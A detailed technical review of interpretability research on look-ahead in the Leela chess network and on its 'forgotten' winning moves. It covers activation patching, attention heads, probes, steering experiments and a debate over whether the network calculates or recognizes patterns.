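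A network's answer can be stable even when its activations aren't. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's activations usually end up alternating between two states, even on mazes it solves. Instability is a worse sign in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another recurrent network. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that in most of the model's failures on 30-by-30 mazes, the activations were still unstable at the end of the run.

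Some systems that work differently also fail on long routes. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested models that solve a maze by generating a video of the path. Their success rate dropped sharply when the path was longer than 10 to 12 steps. On the 8-by-8 mazes, path length correlated with success at −0.81, while obstacle density had almost no correlation with it. The DRC's routes fade at a similar distance, but the cause is probably different, because a single video is too short to contain a long solution. Both systems can handle a longer route in stages, the DRC by extending its plan as it moves and the video models by generating one segment at a time.

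Even a very accurate solver can mistake a good route for the best one. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a network that failed only 36 times in six runs of 1,000 mazes. In 31 of those failures, it found a valid path that was too long, usually by two steps. Checking each square against its neighbors can confirm that a path is unbroken, but showing that no shorter path exists requires a comparison across the whole maze.

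## Look-ahead in a chess network, and the case that it is pattern recognition

Unlike the Sokoban network, the Leela network chooses each move in a single pass and carries nothing over to the next. Jenner and colleagues nevertheless found information about later moves in its activations, and showed that in certain positions its choice depends on that information. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as p.b. accepts the measurements but doubts that they show look-ahead. In p.b.'s view, the network has learned to recognize patterns that happen to take several moves to play out.

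### Positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues filtered out easy puzzles with a weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if Little Demon 2 gave a probability of at most 10 percent to every move the solving side has to play, and the Leela network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent. Little Demon 2 also had to give at least 50 percent to the opponent's reply. This made the reply fairly obvious, so there was one particular third move to look for.

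The 22,500 puzzles that met these conditions make up 2.5 percent of the original set. They include the knight sacrifice described earlier (knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 mate).

To find an altered copy of each position for activation patching, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those in which the Leela network's probability for the original best move fell below 10 percent while Little Demon 2's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They then used the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least.

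### The square where the rook will land

The shift in the knight sacrifice, from the altered square to h4 and then to g6, also appears in averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent.

For comparison, the researchers took the strongest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 37 percent. This is a demanding comparison because the largest of 61 effects is likely to be high partly by chance.

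The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or losing information about it may not lower the network's rating of the first move. For example, if the network lost the information that the pawn can take the knight, it would not rate the knight move any lower.

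The effect varies a good deal between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told the host, Daniel Filan, that some puzzles show no effect at all. He and his colleagues looked at some of these and could usually explain them, but he conceded that this need not convince readers. Where there is an effect, a small intervention often lowers the probability the network gives the correct move from 50 or 60 percent to around 10.

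### Heads that carry information between moves

The policy head reads only the squares where a move starts and ends, so information about the rook on h4 can affect the knight move only if the network first carries it to the knight's start or end square.

Jenner and colleagues looked for the attention head that carries information about later moves by patching each of the network's 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first.

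The researchers then set that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights the network has in any given position. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead did far less harm.

But it matters this much only in a minority of puzzles, so the information must often travel by other routes. L12H12 also seems to be partly specialized for sacrifices. In the 17 percent of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the result reverses, and the other 4,095 weights matter more than the single one. Most of the study's other effects are weaker in these puzzles but in the same direction.

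The piece-movement heads, which follow the moves of a particular kind of piece, seem to compute what that piece could do after a future move. The researchers counted 22 for the knight, 27 for the bishop and 29 for the rook, together over a fifth of all the heads. They blocked what the relevant heads carry away from the third move's landing square, but left open the connection to the square the piece comes from. The network could still represent the move itself, but could not use these heads to determine what the piece would attack from its new square.

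This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. The paper explains the experiment using the rook on h4, but the test did not include the knight sacrifice, because that line ends in mate on the third move and the test covered only lines that continue beyond it.

### Reading the third move from the activations

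Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move. The probe compares the activations at each square y with those at the square t where the first move lands:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c.

Here h stands for the activations at a square, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. The formula copies the way an attention head computes its weights, because L12H12's behavior had suggested that the network itself compares these two squares. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

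After layer 12, the probe identified the correct landing square in 92 percent of puzzles not used to train it. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 percent on a network with random parameters. Guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6 percent of the time, so even a random network passes on some useful information about the board, but most of the 92 percent must come from what the Leela network learned.

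A random network is a fairly weak baseline for this comparison because it hasn't been trained on chess. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used stronger baselines. It studied an image-generating chess model trained to draw only its own next move. Probes on this model predicted the squares of its follow-up move with an average precision of 47.1 percent, 5.7 points above the best baseline. The baselines included a description of the board that contained the correct first move. Jenner and colleagues used a different model and scoring method, so their 92 percent may beat similar baselines by a much wider margin. But a probe given the first move could predict some third moves without using information from the network, and comparison with a random network can't show how many.

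The chess probe also falls short of the Sokoban probes, which let experimenters redirect the agent. Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often makes the network play worse, but that unrelated changes of similar size do as much damage. He had no result in which adding a direction made the network choose a different line. The patching and blocking experiments show that the network needs the information about the third move, but not that an experimenter can write in a new plan and have the network follow it.

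### Why the study can't measure reliability

The selection excludes the network's failures, so a network that looked ahead correctly in 30 percent of difficult positions could produce the same 92 percent as one that did so in 99 percent. The study can't show how often look-ahead fails, or what the activations contain when the network plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the three tests on puzzles that the network gets wrong.

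The study also does not show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. In a discussion under the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, although he had not measured this. He added that much of the network's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions, and that these decisions add up over a game. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that look-ahead is always running to some extent but that simpler rules often determine the move without it.

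### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the solving side's third and fourth moves. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4, so its label is 112. A line whose first three moves all land on different squares has the label 123.

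The sorting turned out to matter a great deal. How strongly the network's choice depends on a future move varies with how that move relates to the two before it:

| Last three moves of the line | Effect of patching the final landing square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
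| The opponent moves, and the player captures on that square | Weak |

The same ranking holds for the third and fifth moves, and roughly for the seventh. In some kinds of line, L12H12 also carries information directly to the first move's landing square from the fifth move's, and occasionally from the seventh's. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network uses the same mechanism for moves at several distances into the future.

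The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its landing square has a small effect, and a probe for it scores only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz thinks the network's look-ahead ends at about this point. His probes can also detect the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves has no clear effect.

Which heads matter most depends on the position. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. In three-move lines where every move lands on a different square, no single head stands out. A general procedure for examining future moves would presumably treat these cases more alike. But a collection of unrelated patterns would be unlikely to use the same head for the third, fifth and seventh moves.

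### More than one line

Cruz then tested whether the network considers alternatives. He searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and assigned a high probability to one continuation of each. He excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares, which left 609 puzzles.

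Patching the landing square of one first move made the other more likely. This is almost inevitable, because the policy head scores a move partly from its landing square and the probabilities must add up to one. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network favor the first move of the other line. This result is more informative because it shows that the network's preference between two moves depends partly on what would follow each. The effects were fairly small, and the four groups of puzzles for which Cruz plots results contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

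Jenner told Filan about a similar, unpublished test. He and his colleagues set up a few positions in which either of two first moves leads to mate. The network's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves but fell sharply when they intervened on both, as if either move alone were enough for a high evaluation. They never found a way to collect enough such positions for a proper experiment.

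Newer Leela networks seem to work in a similar way. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the layers of one of them, BT4, with thousands of simpler components called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning in chess. One of their examples is the same knight sacrifice. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and later features passed that information to g6. Another part of the computation represented the fact that Black's pawn on h7 covers g6. This account is more detailed than the one for the older network, but it describes a single position.

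Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that most influence each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7 percent on average, so BT4 appears to process candidate moves largely in parallel. But the design of the policy head would encourage separate processing even in a network that never looked ahead, so the small overlap doesn't show that BT4 follows each candidate several moves deep.

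### Patterns that span several moves

p.b. objects that a network could learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers its escape on g8, and a rook is ready to swing over to the h-file. At first the network would sometimes play the move when the combination doesn't work, and training would then teach it the exceptions one by one. For example, the sacrifice fails if Black has a knight on g2, which guards h4, or a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

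Such a network would have to keep track of h4, because the pattern holds only if the rook can go there. Damaging the activations at h4 would therefore spoil its choice of move, an attention head would have to carry information from h4 to g6, and a probe could find the rook move. In p.b.'s view, then, the experiments couldn't tell the two explanations apart even in principle, because they show that the network has the information but not how it got it.

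The explanations lead to different predictions for exceptions that were absent from training. Suppose no training game included a bishop dropping back to block this mate. A network that follows the line move by move could still find the block, using what it learned about bishops and checks in general. A network that relies on the pattern would play the knight to g6 and lose a piece for nothing. If p.b. is right, the network's basin (the positions from which it reliably wins) would have gaps wherever training supplied too few examples, and their locations would be hard to predict.

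Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between pattern recognition and look-ahead. The network might learn the exception for a rook on h4 only, for a rook anywhere on the h-file, for any mate by a rook, or for mates by bishops as well. As the pattern becomes more general, it eventually becomes hard to distinguish from an algorithm. He placed the Leela network somewhere in the middle, citing the piece-movement heads, which work across a wide range of positions. For p.b., look-ahead means being able to examine a line unlike anything seen before and be nearly certain of the result, so the breadth of a pattern doesn't matter.

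The two disagree partly about what "look-ahead" means. A detailed enough multi-move pattern could meet Jenner and colleagues' definition, and by that definition the evidence from their selected puzzles is strong. They did not test whether the network's look-ahead extends to unfamiliar combinations, which is the ability p.b. has in mind. Cruz likewise lists as a limitation of his work that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

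### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test that compares the network's choice of move with its estimate of the chances of winning. If the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, its estimate should be close to 100 percent. The estimate could be much lower if the network chooses the move because the position resembles positions from its training.

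The test used composed chess problems, which people invent for their difficulty and elegance and which rarely resemble game positions. The initial 193,704 problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, 54,424 remained. In many of those, White wins easily and the only challenge is to find the fastest mate, which the network was not trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

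The network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It did better on the deeper mates than on the shallow ones, although deeper mates are usually harder for people and search programs. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40 percent in the mates it solved, regardless of their depth, and about 30 percent in those it didn't. In the solved problems where White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to around zero, even though White was winning.

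These results are difficult to square with a network that usually calculates to the end of the line. They leave room for one that sometimes does. Suppose the network estimates 95 percent when it has seen the mate and 30 percent when it hasn't. If it saw the mate in a share f of the problems it solved, then

0.95f + 0.30(1 − f) = 0.40, so f ≈ 0.15.

On these invented assumptions, look-ahead would account for about one solution in seven. The true share could be lower, because the solved problems may have been better positions for White, as p.b. suspects. It could also be higher if the network sometimes uses a line to choose its move without fully reflecting that line in its estimate.

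The result for depth is weaker evidence. As p.b. points out, composers of short problems have only a few moves to work with and probably make the first one more surprising. If so, short problems would be harder to solve by either look-ahead or pattern recognition.

BT4 shows the opposite trend on puzzles from real games. Lin and colleagues measured its accuracy without search on Lichess mates of different lengths:

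| Length of mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

This is what p.b. would expect from look-ahead, but pattern recognition would produce it too. Long forced mates are rarer in games, so a network sees fewer examples. Lin and colleagues had 20,000 puzzles for each of the shorter mates but only 5,000 for mate in five. Neither trend can show whether a network is looking ahead or recognizing patterns unless depth is separated from how surprising or familiar the first move is.

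### How far the two sides agree

Jenner's main reply was that the composed problems were too hard. He suspected that the network often played the right first move because it looked natural, without working out the position. Its low estimates would then correctly reflect that it hadn't found the win. To avoid this problem, he and his colleagues had used the weaker network to filter their own puzzles, so a correct first move was better evidence that the Leela network had found the tactic.

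The same filter had occurred to p.b., who decided against it because removing every position a small network can solve might leave only positions that are unusually hard for all such networks. A poor result on those would prove little. Jenner offered to rerun the comparison on p.b.'s data.

Jenner and p.b. ended up closer to agreement than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner said that his tests covered a narrow set of puzzles and that look-ahead may account for only a small part of the network's strength. He also expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. conceded that the results fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps.

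Even so, p.b. considered the evidence enough to rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of the network's success at puzzles or at predicting results. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because composed problems are a small and unusual group of positions, and a network could fail to calculate in them but still calculate in simpler tactics from real games. Jenner's unpublished positions with two routes to mate suggest this, since the network's evaluation did respond to the mates.

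### An experiment that could separate the two views

In the earlier discussion, p.b. proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. The experimenter would remove every example of one tactical motif, such as mate on the back rank, from the data for predicting mates, but keep those examples in the data for choosing moves. The network would still learn to play the combination, and the experiment would test whether it also predicts that the combination ends in mate.

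A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it would play, reach the final position and recognize the mate there. But a network that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect this motif with mate, so p.b. expects it to predict few or none of these mates correctly.

The result might not settle the argument. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing motif was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He also thought success was more likely if the two predictions share most of their computation. A network could then succeed without following any line of moves, because the removed mates resemble others still in the data. To be convincing, the experiment would have to remove progressively broader motifs and measure where performance breaks down.

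Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest substitute is *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which studies a different chess transformer. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's choices, after excluding every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same color. This removed about 2.5 million of some 528 million positions.

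The network then solved 54.7 percent of 1,000 puzzles of the removed kind from start to finish, compared with 58.8 percent of 1,000 ordinary ones. The drop is small, given that training included no such positions, and part of it could be chance with samples of this size. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights and four rooks, however, the network's move was legal 90 percent of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time. Many moves may be good on such boards, but the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14 percent of the time.

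The network handles mildly unfamiliar positions but breaks down on extreme ones, as we would expect on either view. Mészáros and colleagues removed unusual sets of pieces, whereas p.b.'s experiment would remove a tactic. A back-rank mate works the same way with three queens on the board as with one, so a network that had learned the pattern could apply it without looking ahead.

The two explanations could be partly tested without new training. Jenner and colleagues already generate hundreds of altered copies of each puzzle, but they keep only those in which the Leela network no longer favors the original move. Stockfish could identify every copy in which that move no longer wins, including those where the network still plays it. If the network mainly missed refutations that rarely occur in games, such as the bishop dropping back to h6, this would support p.b.'s explanation. If it caught rare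 and common refutations equally often, the case for general look-ahead would be much stronger.

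## Winning moves the chess network finds and does not play

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the Leela network solves. Sandmann and colleagues examined its failures in a study released in 2025 and revised in November 2026. They looked for "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move ranks first after an intermediate layer but not in the network's output. Such puzzles test the premise that a network's plan determines its action.

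### How strength grows with depth

The researchers found forgotten puzzles by using the logit lens to get a choice of move from every layer. Their version skips the later layers and removes the constant terms, called biases, that those layers would add. Keeping the biases in the rescaling steps changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points and hardly changes which puzzles count as forgotten.

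A related method, the tuned lens, trains a small decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output. The researchers avoided it because they wanted to study disagreements between intermediate layers and the output, and this training penalizes any such disagreement.

They number the 15 layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the last but one, and reading layer 14 gives the network's normal move. In their main tournament, the version for each depth always played its top-ranked move and met every opponent in 400 games:

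| Layer read | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before layer 0 | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 8 | 1030 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

The rating rises by 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The last layer alone adds 598 points, and by the standard Elo formula a player with a lead that large scores about 97 percent against the weaker one. The versions showed a similar jump when they played other bots on Lichess, where their blitz ratings were 946 at layer 11, 1482 at layer 13 and 2099 for the complete network.

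These ratings may understate what the earlier layers have computed. The output stage was trained to decode activations from the last layer and may decode earlier ones incorrectly. Some of the late rise could therefore come from the activations reaching the form that the output stage was trained on.

### What the network plays instead

Sandmann and colleagues selected their puzzles much as Jenner's group had. The weaker network had to give the first move a probability below 5 percent and the opponent's reply more than 70 percent. The Leela network also had to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50 percent when shown the position in which it is played. This last condition ensures that the network can finish the combination once the first move has been played for it, but not that it computed the whole line beforehand.

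The search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In 87.3 percent of them, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material drops below its starting value at some point in the line. The solutions to 45.6 percent end in checkmate. The first move is nearly always a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but in 68.3 percent of the puzzles the network replaces it with a quiet move.

On average, the network gives the correct move a probability of 16.9 percent and all other winning moves together 0.7 percent, so it isn't simply choosing a different win. It gives another 27.0 percent to moves that clearly lose, and most of the rest to moves that leave the game roughly level.

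Some of these failures are much narrower than others. In one puzzle, the network's final output gives a queen sacrifice that forces mate a probability of 36.0 percent and a pawn move 36.1 percent. In another, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice reaches 88 percent at layer 10 but falls to 12 percent at the output. The network instead plays a rook check, which leaves a position that Stockfish rates as about equal.

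The researchers applied the same method to four other Leela networks with different widths, depths and training, and found forgotten puzzles in all of them too.

### The value head sees the win one move later

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head favored the position after the correct move over the positions that other moves led to. But it evaluated these positions after the moves had been made, so the result may not mean that the network had identified the correct move when it chose another.

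In the puzzle position, the value head's average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6 percent, and it rises to 75.6 percent after the correct move. In solved puzzles, the estimate is 63.0 percent before the move and 88.6 percent after it.

The researchers explain the low starting figure by showing that the value head's estimate is consistent with the policy head's move probabilities. When they average the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by those probabilities, they get 23.0 percent, close to the 21.6 percent the value head gives directly. The value head therefore behaves as if the network will probably miss the win.

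That agreement doesn't explain why both heads miss the win. The value head was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and a search nearly always finds these wins. If a finished solution were available to the value head, its estimate should be high. The low estimate suggests that the network has information favoring the right move but hasn't established that the move wins.

The test by p.b. on composed problems made the same comparison, and this result is also evidence against the idea that the network usually calculates to the end of the line. But the estimate for solved puzzles, 63.0 percent, is well above the 40 percent that p.b. found for solved mates, which fits Jenner's objection that composed problems are unusually hard.

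### A mate in two, layer by layer

The mate in two from the start of this report shows how a solution can rise and fall. Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1 with check, and then give mate on the next move. Three other queen captures are possible, and the queen can also retreat to c8 or d7:

| Layer read | Correct capture on f1 | Other three queen captures | Retreats to c8 or d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
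| 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.03% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.6% | 61.7% |

After layer 0, the four queen captures together have 98 percent of the probability. The correct one already ranks first, but this early in the network, that looks like a general preference for captures. The network doesn't clearly separate the correct capture from the others until layer 12. That layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information about the third move, so look-ahead probably contributes to the change.

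The correct move then loses most of its probability in two stages. Its log odds fall by 2.8 between layers 12 and 13 and by another 2.0 in the last layer. It still ranks first at layer 13, so if we tracked only which move ranks first, the whole reversal would appear to happen in the last layer, even though the larger fall comes earlier.

The network chooses the retreat to c8, with a probability of 37.0 percent. That move keeps the queen but loses the game. Stockfish then puts Black nearly five pawns behind. The network's own value head gives Black a 98.9 percent chance of losing after the retreat and a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the correct capture.

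Before either move, its estimate of Black's chance of winning is 1.4 percent. Even the 5.8 percent that the policy head leaves on the winning move should make the estimate about

0.058 × 99.8 ≈ 5.8 percent.

In this puzzle, then, the value head gives even less weight to the mate than the policy head does.

### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. Although the network doesn't play the correct move in these puzzles, it still gives that move some probability, so the researchers could measure how much each intervention lowered the probability.

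Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and the effect of the third move's landing square again faded after layer 11. Because averages can't show how many individual puzzles have the effect, the researchers also checked each puzzle separately. They counted look-ahead as present if patching a future landing square did more harm than 95 percent of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, 85.9 percent met this criterion.

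The researchers then set to zero the one attention weight in L12H12 that links the landing squares of the third and first moves. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 percent of forgotten puzzles, about as often as in the solved puzzles of the original study. In 61.6 percent of forgotten puzzles, removing this weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The researchers tested four other heads from *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found that two behaved like L12H12 and two had no visible effect.

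Probes identified the third move in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved ones. Because the network doesn't choose the correct first move in forgotten puzzles, the researchers gave the probe that move's landing square. Probes on a random network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the positions themselves.

The researchers conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these puzzles. The three tests are good evidence that it operates, but the lower probe score and the value head's low estimates leave some doubt that it does so normally. It could be producing a weaker signal than it does in solved puzzles.

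### Where the correct move loses its lead

Sandmann and colleagues attribute most of the override to the last layer's feed-forward step. This step processes each square separately, so it can't bring in information from other squares and can only change how much weight the network gives to information already at each square. The override therefore looks more like a learned preference than a late discovery that the sacrifice fails.

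But the last layer can't be the only cause, because the correct move still ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7 percent of forgotten puzzles. In the rest, it has already dropped from first place, although the last layer may push it down further.

### A late shift towards safe play

The solutions are mostly sacrifices, and the network usually plays quiet moves instead, so the researchers suspected it had learned a preference for safety, which they call a safety prior. They measured this preference with Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine whose evaluation adds up human-readable terms such as king safety and threats.

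For each legal move, they calculated how much it changes one of these terms, and then averaged the changes using a layer's move probabilities. Suppose a quiet move improves a position's safety score by 30 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent has a preference of

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 14.

A layer with the probabilities reversed scores −34. On 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favored creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

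To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers steered the network against it. They found the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for a given term, and averaged it over all squares of 10,000 game positions, none of them puzzles. They then scaled the result to a chosen fraction of the activations' average length and added or subtracted it at every square.

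The best setting subtracts half that length at layer 13, along the direction for reducing the opponent's threats, and recovers 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers chose this setting on a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles and removed the 53 that appeared in both sets, so they did not tune it on the puzzles they used to test it.

On the general puzzles, steering let the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed and made it fail 129 it had solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. When the settings were chosen on half of these puzzles and tested on the other half, the solve rate on the test halves averaged 92.4 percent over 200 random splits. Steering in 50 random directions had much less effect.

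### What the steering recovers

Almost half of the 519 new solutions were not forgotten puzzles. Steering recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4 percent of those whose solution had never ranked first at any layer. The network had failed about 1,140 puzzles in all. If f of them were forgotten, then

0.624f + 0.344(1,140 − f) = 519, so f ≈ 450.

About 280 of the new solutions therefore came from forgotten puzzles and about 240 from the others. In those 240, no middle layer had made the correct move its first choice, so making the network play more aggressively apparently helps with puzzles in general.

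The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles is some evidence for the override, but the correct move may also have ranked higher in those puzzles to begin with. A fairer comparison would match forgotten and never-solved puzzles by the correct move's output probability.

More direct evidence for the override comes from steering the network at layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability changed almost as usual through the intermediate layers. About three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the last layer, so steering worked mainly by changing what happened there.

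### Puzzles reward aggression

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles favor forcing moves, which makes it hard to tell whether a change has repaired the network or just made it more reckless. In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice, so almost any change that made such moves more likely would lead the network to solve some of these puzzles.

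To see whether this accounts for the results, the researchers measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better than predicted.

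This is reasonable evidence that risk matters beyond the type of move. It doesn't show that steering improves the network's judgment of risk, because every puzzle has a winning move and that move is usually bold. A test on positions where a tempting sacrifice fails, such as altered copies of these puzzles, would show how many new mistakes the steering causes. Complete games would be a further test, since the network would have to defend as well as attack.

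### Sacrifices found by luck

The middle layers play at a rating of about 1,000 and favor threats over safety, so they will sometimes choose a winning sacrifice without calculating why it wins. The solution needs to rank first at only one intermediate layer for the puzzle to count as forgotten, so a lucky match at any of them is enough.

Filtering with the weaker network removes moves that are obvious to that network, but the middle layers of the Leela network may favor different moves by default. In the mate in two, the correct capture ranked first at layer 0, long before L12H12 could have carried any information about the mate.

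The best control for luck is to remove the look-ahead information and see whether the intermediate solution survives. The researchers did this for the 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13:

| Attention weights removed | Correct move loses first place at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The L12H12 weight between the third and first moves | 29.9% |
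| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| That L12H12 weight and the matching one in L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

Many of these solutions therefore depend on look-ahead. The researchers regard the figures as lower bounds, because the information can also travel through other heads. But some of the solutions that survive could be due to luck.

In the 3,781 forgotten puzzles where the correct move ranked first at layer 13, removing both look-ahead weights displaced that move in 32.2 percent of cases, compared with 8.4 percent for the control. The difference is about 900 puzzles, or roughly 10 percent of the full set of 8,648. For those 900, there is direct evidence that look-ahead helped put the winning move in first place shortly before the network dropped it. The true number is probably higher, but this test can't measure how much higher.

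In one of the clearer cases, the correct move is a pawn sacrifice that wins a queen. The network gives it a probability of 0.8 percent at layer 12, 41.9 percent at layer 13, where it ranks first, and 11.2 percent at the output. The move never ranks first before layer 13, so the weak middle layers can't have found it by luck.

### Whether the training target is to blame

The policy head learns to match a search rather than to solve puzzles. If that search avoided these sacrifices, the network would be doing what it was trained to do. To test this, the researchers ran the search used in training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

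The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits, and that move had the most visits in 99.4 percent of puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would have pushed the network toward the solution. The researchers conclude that the objective itself doesn't cause the override. They think the network learned a preference that works on the training positions and also applies it to unfamiliar ones.

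That rules out a wrong target for these positions, but training minimizes an average penalty over many positions with one set of parameters. A preference that causes a few bad errors can survive if it helps often enough elsewhere. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is higher when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often:

| Puzzles | Penalty at layer 13 | Penalty at the output | Effect of the last layer |
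|---|---|---|---|
| 8,648 forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 | 0.507 worse |
| 23,601 solved | 1.026 | 0.523 | 0.503 better |

The last layer raises the average penalty on forgotten puzzles by almost exactly as much as it lowers it on solved ones. There are 2.7 times as many solved puzzles, so the layer lowers the average penalty over the two sets by about 0.23. Even training on only these puzzles would therefore have favored keeping the last layer over skipping it. A better network might keep the benefit without the harm, and the training objective would not penalize that.

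These figures call for some caution because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the output was right. This makes the last layer look worse on forgotten puzzles and better on solved ones than it would on an unsorted sample.

### What the last layer costs and adds

The same trade-off appears when the network guides a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the Leela engine with the policy read either from the output or from layer 13. A node is one position in the search, and with a single node the engine plays the policy's top move. These are the shares of puzzles in which it played the correct first move:

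| Puzzles and policy used | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes | 800 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten, layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved, output | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved, layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

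The 0 and 100 percent in the first column follow from how the researchers defined the two sets. The last layer slows the search for the win on forgotten puzzles. It helps on solved puzzles, but searching eight nodes removes most of the difference.

Without search, playing layer 13's move instead of the final output would solve about 3,780 puzzles that the network now gets wrong, but lose about 5,500 that it now solves. The last layer therefore gains more wins than it loses, even on hard puzzles that mostly reward sacrifices. In complete games, it adds nearly 600 rating points.

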